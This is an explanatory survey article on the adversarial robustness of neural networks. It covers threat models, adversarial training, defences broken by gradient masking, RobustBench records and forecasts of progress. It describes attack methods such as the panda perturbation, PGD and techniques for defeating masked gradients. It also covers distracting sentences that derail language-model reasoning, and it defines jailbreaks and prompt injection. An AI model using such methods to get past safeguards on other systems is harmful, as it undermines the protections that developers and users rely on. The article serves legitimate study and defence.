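# Expected progress in the adversarial robustness of neural networks, and whether the problem will be solved

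## What adversarial robustness means and what would count as solving it

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct or acceptable outputs when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Such an input is called an adversarial example. The subject matters mainly for neural networks, the layered mathematical functions behind present-day image recognition, chatbots and AI agents. A neural network learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, and one that does very well on ordinary inputs can do very badly on inputs that a person could hardly tell apart from those. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in image classifiers in 2013, and researchers have been trying to eliminate it ever since. Whether they will succeed depends partly on how success is defined, and people use at least four definitions.

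### An image case and a language-model case

The best-known example involves a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fed it to GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into categories. They then worked out, for every number that makes up the image, whether nudging that number up or down would increase the network's error, and moved all of them by the same tiny step in the harmful direction:

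$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's parameters and $J$ the error that training is meant to reduce. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ is the list of rates at which the error changes as each number in the image changes. The step $\epsilon$ was 0.007, about the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the changed one "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the figure reprinted in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists.

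Training uses nearly the same calculation as the attack, but it adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, while the attack adjusts the image to increase it. Anyone who can train a network therefore has the tools to attack it.

Someone attacking a language model changes words instead of pixels. Suppose you flip a fair coin twelve times and the first two flips are heads. The chance of at least ten heads in total is the chance of at least eight in the remaining ten flips, which is 56 sequences out of 1,024, or 7/128. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the researchers added "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives" to the end of this problem, DeepSeek V3's answer changed from 7/128 to 7/32, which is four times too large.

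The cat sentence illustrates the problem well, but the result is weaker than its fame suggests. According to the paper's abstract, it more than doubles a model's chance of error on any maths problem, but irrelevant trivia did not raise the error rate of DeepSeek R1, a stronger model that reasons step by step. A misleading question ("Could the answer possibly be around 175?") doubled that rate. In *Seirênes*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write plausible but misleading hints for maths problems, and the hints cut the accuracy of even top GPT and Gemini models by roughly 4 to 5 percentage points.

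### Threat models

A claim that a model is robust means little until it comes with a threat model: a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) puts the case in terms of falsifiability. Without a threat model, either no experiment could refute the claim or a silly one could. (Swap the panda photograph for a photograph of a gibbon, and the network "fails" to answer panda.)

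Threat models usually classify attackers by how much they know about the model. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) separates white-box access, where the attacker has the architecture, parameters and training data, from black-box access, where the attacker can only send queries and read the responses. Gray-box access lies between the two; the attacker might know the architecture but not the parameter values. The panda attack needs white-box access because computing the gradient requires the parameters. The search that found the cat sentence was black-box. GPT-4o kept rewriting problems until DeepSeek V3 got them wrong. A full threat model also limits the number of queries, the computing power and the time.

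In practice the grades overlap, because an attacker who cannot see inside the target, or cannot afford to query it often, can develop the attack on a substitute model. Rajeev and colleagues searched for their sentences on V3, which is cheap to query, and then used them on R1.

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of attempts or of attacked cases in which it works, so the figure depends on the denominator. Rajeev and colleagues report three such figures in one paper. The search, allowed up to 20 rewrites per problem, made V3 fail on 35% of the 1,618 problems it had first answered correctly. About 20% of those successful rewrites also led to wrong answers from R1. On 225 freshly drawn problems, at least one of three fixed sentences made R1 go wrong in 4.5% of cases, against 1.5% from ordinary variation. These figures are consistent with one another, but quoting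 any one of them as "the success rate against DeepSeek" would be misleading. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and vehicles, warns against comparing success rates across threat models at all.

### The formal condition, and why measured robustness is an upper bound

For image classifiers the threat model fits in one line. Let $p(c \mid x)$ be the probability that a network assigns to class $c$ for input $x$, and let $c^*$ be the correct class. In the notation of Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, an attack looks for a change $\delta$ such that

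$$\arg\max_{c}\, p(c \mid x+\delta) \neq c^* \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon .$$

The first part requires the network's top answer to be wrong. The second requires the change to be no larger than the perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the limit set by the threat model. The change is measured with a norm, a rule for the size of a change. The most common is the $L_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single number in the input. On CIFAR-10, a standard test set of tiny colour pictures in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255. Each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, can then change by up to 8, independently of the others, so a value of 100 could become anything from 92 to 108.

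Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test inputs that the model gets right. Robust accuracy, in its ideal sense, is the share of test inputs for which no $\delta$ meets both conditions. It cannot exceed clean accuracy, because changing nothing is always within the budget.

Nobody can check the ideal version by brute force. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and with 17 permitted values for each, there are up to $17^{3072}$ variants, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. Researchers instead run the strongest attacks they have and count an input as robust if all of them fail. These attacks can miss a $\delta$ that exists, so every measured score is an upper bound on the true one, and a better attack can only lower it.

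A weak attack may overstate a model's robustness only slightly. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) note in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a 40-step attack that takes little compute gives accuracies about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack, the set of four attacks used for the main public ranking. But the overstatement can also be nearly the whole score. In a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini described a defence from a leading security conference with 92% clean accuracy. Under its inventors' own attack, on a subset of the test images, accuracy rose to 100%. This meant the attack was changing the images in the wrong direction, so Carlini reversed the sign, a one-character change, and accuracy fell to 5%.

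*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) finds that researchers often use flawed methods to evaluate the attacks that test robustness, so a weak attack can pass for a strong one. For language models, *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) predicts that fewer outsiders will re-test published defences, because running the models is expensive and current attacks on them are inefficient. Without re-testing, the upper bound on a defence's robustness can stay far too high for years.

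### Language models have no natural budget

The formal condition that an attacker may change an input by at most $\epsilon$ does not carry over well to language models. An attack on an image of a panda is interesting only if the image still shows a panda, and $\epsilon$ is a rough proxy for that. But a developer who does not want a chatbot to explain bomb-making does not want it to do so for any input. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make this their central difficulty in *Position*. Because the safety property no longer depends on the input, there is no reference point for limiting the size of a change, and researchers almost always leave the attacker unbounded. With open models, the attacker may even retrain the network, which would be pointless to study in image classifiers because anyone can ruin a classifier by retraining it.

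Failure is also harder to define for language models than for classifiers. A classifier fails when it outputs the wrong label, but there is no formal test for whether a text contains usable bomb instructions. Researchers typically have another language model judge the output, and many of these judges classify any reply other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless.

Practitioners therefore name attacks by what they get past. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitors that keep a deployed model from giving dangerous help. A jailbreak is an input that gets past a language model's safeguards, and a prompt injection gets an AI agent to follow an instruction hidden in material it reads, such as a web page. Chatbots may be easier to defend than image classifiers in one respect, because a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs, whereas a classifier has to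 be right about everything. Rando and colleagues are not persuaded by this argument, because a user can break a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces.

### Four meanings of "solved"

The most modest standard is that a model matches human accuracy on a benchmark's attacked test images. For CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model, and estimated from this small study that human accuracy levels off at around 90%. In roughly a tenth of cases, the attack had changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. A model could therefore meet this standard without a perfect score. The standard is also narrow, because it covers only one dataset and one kind of change. A model that met it could still be fooled by a rotated image or a printed sticker.

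A stricter standard asks for proof. Izza and Marques-Silva, in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, describe robustness as deciding that no adversarial example exists, either around one given input (local robustness) or across the whole input space (global robustness). Such a guarantee goes by the name of certified robustness, and it gets rid of the upper-bound problem by coming from the other side:

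$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\leq\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\leq\; \text{measured robust accuracy}$$

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model gets right and for which the proof succeeds. No future attack within the budget can lower it. An image classifier cannot meet the global version, taken literally, because any classifier that sometimes answers "cat" and sometimes "dog" has a boundary between the two, and small changes will flip inputs right next to it. Complete proof is possible, though, when there are few enough cases to check. For example, a program that searches every line of play in tic-tac-toe cannot lose.

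Security engineers tend to think in terms of cost instead, and count a system as secure when breaking it costs more than attackers can or will pay. Most major operating systems almost certainly contain flaws that would give a remote attacker full control, but finding one is beyond most attackers. Cryptography has done better. The Data Encryption Standard of 1975 was broken in 1999, largely because its keys were short, but its 2001 successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard, has withstood decades of scrutiny. A cost standard needs a date, because attacks can get cheaper, as they did against the 1975 cipher. It also needs a named attacker, because a sum that stops a hobbyist will not stop a state. Finally, it has to allow for reuse. Rajeev and colleagues paid once for the search that found their three sentences, and anyone can now paste them for free.

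The fourth standard concerns only consequences. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, proposed in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that adversarial robustness is solved if no one can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. FAR.AI meant this as a low bar. An AI system that other parties could permanently trick into handing over 10% more in a trade would pass. So would one that attackers could briefly turn almost entirely to their own ends, provided the damage was not permanent and they eventually ran out of ways to exploit it. The standard also applies to whole systems, and a system can be safe even if the model inside it is not. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), Raff, Benaroch and Farris note that current defences have a high cost and reduce accuracy, and suggest that other design choices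 may remove the risk without them.

A system can meet one of these standards and fail the others. In a toy example from FAR.AI, a self-driving car is trained with a reward of 1 point for reaching its destination and a penalty of 10 for crashing, but it is also mistakenly given 3 points for circling the block whenever it sees certain stickers on road signs. Anyone with a few stickers can make the car circle the block, but nobody can use them to make it crash. The car fails the proof standard, because an allowed input produces the wrong behaviour, and the cost standard, because stickers are cheap, but it passes FAR.AI's standard.

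Now take a different car, whose sign classifier is proven robust to every change of up to 8/255 per pixel on every sign it will meet, and which has no other check. A large sticker changes some pixels by far more than 8/255, so the proof still holds but the car may drive through a stop sign. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes a similar weakness in the best defences of its time. They could largely stop changes too small to see, but visible changes that would not confuse a person still beat them easily.

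### "Nobody can" and "nobody will"

A reader commenting on FAR.AI's essay pointed out that if the test is whether anyone exploits AI systems catastrophically, making sure that nobody tries would pass it. The commenter gave the special case of an exploitable AI that is no longer exploitable because it has taken over the world.

The definition concerns what attackers can do, and the rest of FAR.AI's essay suggests that this was intended. The essay discusses a world in which states refrain from attacking each other's AI systems for fear of retaliation, and it counts this as a case where robustness is never solved. But the word "practically" makes motive relevant too, since an attack that nobody would find worth the trouble is arguably not practical. Outside observers would also struggle to tell sound systems from ones that no capable attacker had bothered to attack, because both could go ten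 years without a catastrophe.

For a forecast, it helps to split the risk from deliberate attack in two:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{serious attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{serious attempt})$$

Robustness concerns how likely an attack is to succeed once someone attempts it. Deterrence, policing and lack of interest affect how likely anyone is to try, which can be low for reasons unrelated to the technology and can rise without any change in it. FAR.AI observed in 2023 that people were mostly not losing large sums to AI vulnerabilities, and expected attackers to have more to gain as vulnerable systems spread through the economy. Years with few attacks therefore don't by themselves show technical progress. A better test is whether a serious attempt by a well-funded attacker would succeed.

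The commenter thought this distinction was close to a crux, for some people, about how much robustness research matters, and that seems right. Someone who trusts deterrence to hold can live with breakable systems, but deterrence doesn't protect against accidents. In his talk, Carlini gave this as a reason to want the stronger property: attackers are a good way of finding a system's worst case, and if someone working hard to cause a failure can't do it, it won't happen by chance either.

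When neural networks become robust matters as much as whether they do, and FAR.AI estimated the probabilities that robustness will come before transformative AI, after it, or never. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and science on the scale of the industrial revolution. FAR.AI associates it with a world where a large share of economic output depends on AI systems and those systems probably do some scientific research themselves.

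## The record on image classifiers

Adversarial training, which attacks a model during training and trains it on the results, is the defence that has lasted longest. Every model near the top of the main public ranking depends on it. Most other defences seemed to work until someone attacked them properly. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to the usual 8/255, the best robust accuracy rose from 44% in 2018 to almost 74% in 2024 and has stayed there since.

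### Adversarial training step by step

The standard recipe comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the error $J$ small on average over the training images. Mądry and colleagues looked for parameters that make it small on the worst permitted version of each image:

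$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} J(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

The attacker solves the maximization inside the brackets by finding the change $\delta$ that most increases the error of a fixed network. The trainer solves the minimization outside the brackets by choosing parameters that keep this worst-case error low.

Nobody can solve the attacker's problem exactly for a large network, so the recipe uses a search called projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point within the budget and repeats one step:

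$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

This is the panda attack with a smaller step $\alpha$, followed by a projection $\Pi$ that moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest permitted one. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on the 0 to 255 colour scale. Suppose a colour value is 100 in the original picture, the search starts it at 103, and the gradient keeps pointing towards larger values. The value moves to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection reduces to the limit of 108. The search adjusts all 3,072 numbers in the picture at once and recomputes the gradient after every step, so a number can reverse direction partway through.

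The trainer then computes how the error on the attacked images changes with each weight and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. For the next batch of images, it computes new attacks against the updated network. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, implies that for smooth functions the gradient at the worst-case input gives a valid direction for reducing the worst-case error. Neural networks don't quite meet the theorem's conditions, and seven attack steps don't find the exact worst case, but the error on attacked images fell steadily in the experiments.

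The recipe needs a strong inner search, because a network trained against a weak attack may resist only that attack. To check whether PGD was getting stuck, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images. The end points lay far apart, but the errors they produced were almost the same, with no extreme outliers. The researchers therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. When they trained with a single large step instead, the network learned to resist the narrow set of changes that step produces, but not PGD. Network size also mattered, because small networks trained against PGD sometimes put every picture in the same class.

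Mądry and colleagues' larger CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 95.2% of ordinary test images with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained version's accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a similar network stayed above 89% accuracy under the strongest attack tried. They concluded that "secure neural networks are within reach" and expected more work along the same lines to produce robust networks for CIFAR-10 as well.

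### What it costs

Every PGD step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a training iteration with the now-usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as a regular one. Their record-holding model, which sorts thumbnails into ten classes, also required 300 million synthetic images and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations.

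Versions of adversarial training that use less compute give up some robustness. Fast adversarial training uses far fewer attack steps, and it is prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses its resistance to multi-step attacks but still resists the simpler attack used in training. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast recipe that avoids this collapse only about half the time, and adds a safeguard that prevented it in all four test runs. The resulting small network scored 50.45% on CIFAR-10. The only higher score in the paper's comparison came from a multi-step method that used several times as much compute.

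Robust models also do worse on ordinary pictures. This loss is part of the robustness tax, which is the ordinary performance given up or the extra resources used to gain robustness. Papers on defences rarely report this loss, so Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, calculated it for the 98 CIFAR-10 models in the public ranking for the 8/255 budget. Their clean accuracy was on average 7.6 percentage points below that of an ordinary model with the same or a similar architecture. Only 41 of them had an exact architecture match, but the average loss for those was similar, at 7.9 points. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the average loss was 17.5 points.

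Robust models lose less accuracy on clean images than they used to. The record robust model classifies 93.68% of clean images correctly, against about 87% for the 2017 network, so clean and robust accuracy have risen together. But the best ordinary model reaches 99.5%, which means the record robust model still makes more than twelve times as many errors on clean images.

### Defences that hid the gradient

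Many researchers looked for defences that needed less computation than adversarial training, and for a while they seemed to have found some. But most attacks use the gradient to find changes to the input that increase the model's error. In gradient masking, a defence removes or scrambles the gradient without removing the adversarial examples, so these attacks fail and the model looks robust.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers identified three types of masking and a way to overcome each.

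- **Shattered gradients** come from a step with no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the picture. A tiny change to the input usually disappears in the rounding, so the computed gradient is zero and the attack stands still. Athalye and colleagues ran such defences as designed in the forward direction, but computed the gradient as if the troublesome step did nothing, or replaced it with a smooth approximation. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong and still good enough over many steps.
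- **Stochastic gradients** come from randomness, for example when a defence randomly transforms each picture first. A gradient computed from one random draw misleads the attacker. The average over many draws does not.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from long chains of computation, such as a loop that repeatedly adjusts the picture. Here the attackers searched only among pictures that the loop leaves unchanged, so they could skip the loop when computing the gradient.

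These techniques completely broke six of the seven defences and partly broke the other, within the threat model each paper had chosen. Accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9% for the six, without any added adversarial training, and to 55% for the other, a defence for handwritten-digit classifiers. Mądry and colleagues' network, also among the nine, kept an accuracy of 47%.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. Defences have to be tested against adaptive attacks because, as Athalye and colleagues point out, a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does. A standard attack may fail only because of an obstacle that a person could get around after reading the defence's code.

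Athalye and colleagues also wrote that researchers should be suspicious of a defense if one-step attacks beat iterative ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, or random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient search misses. Another warning sign is an attack that fails even with no limit on how much it can change the image, since it could replace the whole image.

The defence that Carlini broke by changing one character had an even plainer symptom, since its inventors' own attack made the model more accurate. According to *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, their paper offered an explanation for this and still passed review, several years after the ICLR results. Carlini found this alarming because image classifiers are the easiest case. He said he could tell within two days whether a new image defence worked.

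More sophisticated defences have failed in similar ways. Diffusion-based purification, for example, adds noise to a picture and then uses an image generator to remove it, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes too. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that a 2025 re-evaluation found earlier tests had computed the gradients incorrectly and sampled too little of the defence's randomness. The robustness collapsed once both errors were corrected.

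In 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that gives the network noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. It attracted attention partly because attacks on it produced changes that people could recognise as the target object, which suggested that the network processed pictures somewhat as people do. Later that year a team including Carlini found that the randomness and the layer combination had masked the gradients, and that standard adaptive techniques removed most of the reported robustness.

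### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Adaptive attacks take an expert's time, and two experts may not test a defence equally thoroughly. AutoAttack, published in 2020, was meant to be a test that anyone could run without tuning. Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes. A third looks for the smallest change to the picture that alters the classifier's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches of the picture and uses no gradients, so masking gradients does not stop it. Talluri reports that AutoAttack's inventors ran it on more than 50 published defences and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

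*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, introduced a public leaderboard built around this test. It has three conditions for entry. A defence must in general have non-zero gradients, must not use randomness when classifying, and must not contain an optimisation loop. These conditions closely match the three kinds of masking from 2018. They exclude some defences that might be sound, but Croce and colleagues judged that, unless a defence comes with a proof of robustness, breaking these conditions often only makes gradient attacks harder.

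Four proposed defences at the bottom of the leaderboard score between 0% and 1.4%, compared with 0% for a network with no defence. Two of the four had appeared at leading conferences, which shows why the test was needed.

AutoAttack can itself be fooled, so the leaderboard also records the best known robust accuracy, meaning the lowest score that any attack on the model has produced. The difference can decide who holds the record. MeanSparse is an add-on that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal values. Its inventors put it on top of Bartoldson and colleagues' model in 2024, and AutoAttack gave the combination 75.28%, the highest score on the board. A PGD variant using the 2018 trick for shattered gradients brought it down to 73.10%, which is below the 73.71% of the same model without the add-on. (Bunzel uses the AutoAttack column and so lists 75.28% as the record.)

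Something similar happened to a 2021 defence that added a component based on differential equations to an existing robust model. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.28%, which would have been a record by almost five points. Adversarial images made against the original model and then tested on the new one reduced its accuracy to 64.20%, again below the original model's score.

### The CIFAR-10 series

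The table gives the best known robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 by the end of each year, using the publication dates on RobustBench. The scores also come from RobustBench, not the original papers, so Mądry and colleagues' network appears at 44.04% instead of the 45.8% they measured.

| Year | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of that model | Gain on previous year | What the new record used |
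|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% | – | PGD adversarial training |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% | 15.49 | Extra unlabelled pictures |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% | 6.34 | A larger network and extra pictures |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% | 0.69 | Better ways of varying the training pictures |
| 2022 | 66.56% | 92.23% | 0 | No new record |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% | 4.51 | 50 million synthetic pictures and a modified architecture |
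| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 2.64 | 300 million synthetic pictures and a larger network |
| 2025 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 0 | No new record |

A copy of the RobustBench leaderboard stored in April 2026 had no entry newer than 2024. This may partly reflect a lack of upkeep. In August 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dated the last change to RobustBench's code to the end of March that year. But the research literature has no obvious successor to the 2024 model either. *Lipschitz Thinking* (October 2026), a review of provably robust networks, still gives that model as the state of the art for measured robustness.

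From 2018 to 2024 the record rose by 29.67 points, an average of 4.9 points a year, but progress slowed sharply after 2020. The record rose by 10.9 points a year in the first two years and by 2.0 points a year in the next four. It then stayed flat up to 2026, which lowers the average since 2020 to 1.3 points a year.

A straight-line forecast of when the record will reach 90%, roughly human accuracy on such images, therefore depends heavily on which years are used to calculate the rate. The 2018–2020 rate pointed to 2022. The average rate for 2018–2024 points to 2027, the rate for 2020–2024 to 2032, and the rate for 2020–2026 to 2038.

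Carlini described making this mistake himself. Progress seemed roughly linear in the results available in 2020, and extending that line gave about 90% accuracy by the time of his talk. He had drawn his chart on a logit scale, which plots $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ instead of the accuracy $p$ so that a trend can't pass 100%. This scale doesn't make extrapolation much more reliable. Extrapolating the gains from 2018 to 2020 gives 90% in about 2023, while extrapolating those from 2020 to 2024 gives 90% in about 2036.

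Between 2020 and 2024, the best model's error rate on test images under attack fell from 34% to 26%, so his description of the later years as a plateau is a bit too harsh. But the chart, which he had picked to answer the complaint that he only talked about bad papers, does show that progress slowed in the best work in the field.

Another problem with fitting a line is that the gains did not all come from one steady process. Some came from using more data, and the leaderboard gives a rough idea of how much this mattered. The same type of large network from a 2020 paper scored 57.14% without outside pictures and 65.87% with them. This difference of almost nine points is larger than the whole rise in the record since. By 2023, diffusion models, a kind of image generator, could supply tens of millions of synthetic training pictures, and the record rose again after nearly two years without change.

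Scores have risen more slowly when the network is held fixed. The best score for one popular design, the WideResNet-28-10, was 59.53% in 2019, 62.76% in 2020, 67.31% in 2023 and 67.73% in 2024. In February 2026, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* reported 67.86% for it, using a method that also learns from a diffusion model's internal representations. The best score has risen by a little over a percentage point a year since 2019, but by only about half a point in total since 2023.

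Another jump is still possible. Better image generators produced one in 2023, after a period when extrapolating the latest trend would have predicted no progress. But Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling laws suggest that getting from 74% to 90% with more data and computing power alone would be impractical.

### A forecasting contest

CIFAR-10 also offers a rare chance to compare progress in robustness with what people expected in advance. In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best results on four benchmarks for 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The first round ended like this:

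| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions in specialist subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

Robustness was the only benchmark on which progress fell short of the forecast. The miss of 3.8 points was smaller than the one on MATH, but it equaled the entire expected gain. The 66.6% result matches that of a model from March 2021, so the record had not improved since before the contest began.

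Steinhardt found the contrast somewhat worrying, since it suggested that AI's capabilities were advancing quickly and its safety properties slowly. One round of one contest is weak evidence for this. The robustness result fell inside the forecasters' 90% credible interval, the range they gave a 90% chance of containing it, while the MATH and MMLU results fell outside theirs. The incentives were also weak. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 over four years, shared among some 60 to 70 participants, or about $20 per person per question.

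Forecasters expected the record to reach 70.4% by June 2022. It passed that level in February 2023, about eight months late. It stood at 70.69% in June 2023 and at 73.71% in both June 2024 and June 2025. If the record had risen every year by as much as forecasters expected in the first round, it would have reached about 82% by June 2025.

The forecasters had predicted 21% on MATH for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. The June 2022 result had already beaten the forecasts for 2023 and 2024 and almost matched the one for 2025.

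People can learn from errors like these. Steinhardt made new forecasts for MATH and MMLU in July 2022. *AI forecasting two years in* puts the June 2023 results at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his predictions, close to the middle. The equivalent lesson for robustness would have been to expect a gain of one or two points a year with long pauses, which is roughly what happened.

### How much one small benchmark can show

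Scores depend heavily on the norm, the budget and the dataset. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, RobustBench also ranks models by the $L_2$ norm, which measures the overall size of a change rather than its largest component. At an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, the best model scores 84.97%. Scores are lower on harder datasets. The models that Bunzel collected average 53% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 32% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, a large set of full-sized photographs, they average 47%, even with the attacker limited to half the budget.

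Robustness to one kind of change can also fail to carry over to another. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network recognised 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures covered in heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks recognised 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which helps on average across the full set of corruptions that includes fog.

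A deliberate attacker, however, can choose the case a model handles worst. MultiRobustBench, a 2023 study described by Talluri, tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could choose whichever attack worked best, the models did worse than random guessing. A model that scores 74% against one family of attacks may have almost no protection against an attacker who can use others.

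The benchmark may also assume too strong an attacker. Carlini suggested that the field had perhaps set itself too hard a problem by letting the attacker see the entire model and alter any pixel at will. Many real attackers have less access, which can make a large difference. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 50.0% against a seven-step attack that used its own parameters, 64.2% against the same attack developed on a separately trained copy, and 86.0% against one developed on an ordinarily trained copy. The two higher figures are for an attacker who never queries the real model. An attacker who can try a picture, see the answer and adjust would probably do better.

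## Why adversarial examples exist and whether theory sets a limit

Whether the plateau in the CIFAR-10 record is temporary depends partly on why adversarial examples exist. Researchers disagree about the cause, and the main explanations suggest different remedies. Several theorems also show that robustness is hard or impossible to achieve under certain assumptions.

Human vision is a useful check on arguments that adversarial examples are inevitable. The changes that fool networks generally don't fool people, so if such an argument would apply equally well to people, one of its assumptions is probably false for real images. But people may have weaknesses that nobody has been able to search for, because PGD needs gradients, which nobody can compute for a brain.

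### Many small changes that add up

Early explanations blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued the opposite: networks behave too much like linear functions. A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Against such a classifier, the panda attack moves every number by $\epsilon$ according to the sign of its weight, so all the effects add up. The score then shifts by

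$$\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \epsilon\, n\, m ,$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ the average absolute weight. For a CIFAR-10 picture at the usual budget, $3{,}072 \times 8/255 \approx 96$, so the score shifts by about 96 times the average absolute weight. Suppose that average is 0.05. The shift is then 4.8, which on the usual logistic scale turns 90% confidence in one class into 93% confidence in the other.

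Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its contributions mostly cancel. If all the weights are equally large, the typical shift is about 1.7 times the size of one weight, or 55 times smaller than the attacker's. This is why a classifier can classify a grainy photograph correctly and still misclassify one that looks untouched.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on attacked ones, where each pixel's brightness could change by up to a quarter of the full range. The idea also helps explain why attacks transfer between models. Models trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a change to the input that causes errors in one tends to cause errors in another. When a deep network and a simple linear one both got an attacked digit wrong, they gave the same wrong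 answer 84.6% of the time.

The linear explanation is not strictly true. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured where networks stop behaving linearly and found more nonlinearity in the direction of the attack than in random directions. Multi-step attacks also beat one-step attacks, which they could not do against a linear function. But small changes can add up even when a network is not exactly linear, so the arithmetic above probably still describes a large part of the problem.

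If linearity causes adversarial examples, less linear networks should resist them better. Goodfellow and colleagues tried radial basis function networks, whose units respond only to inputs near a learned point. These still misclassified 55.4% of attacked digits, but with an average confidence of only 1.2% in their mistakes. They also generalise poorly, and deeper versions that resisted attack could not fit their training data. The researchers concluded that networks that are easy to train are also easy to attack, and hoped that better training methods would remove this trade-off. They saw no barrier to robustness in principle, since a large enough network can represent a robust function.

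### Useful features that break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, put the cause in the data instead. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the attacker's best change:

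$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \geq \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0 .$$

Floppy ears might be a robustly useful feature for recognising dogs. A faint pattern that people can't see might predict "dog" just as well, but a tiny change to the image could make it count against "dog". Ordinary training rewards both kinds of feature equally.

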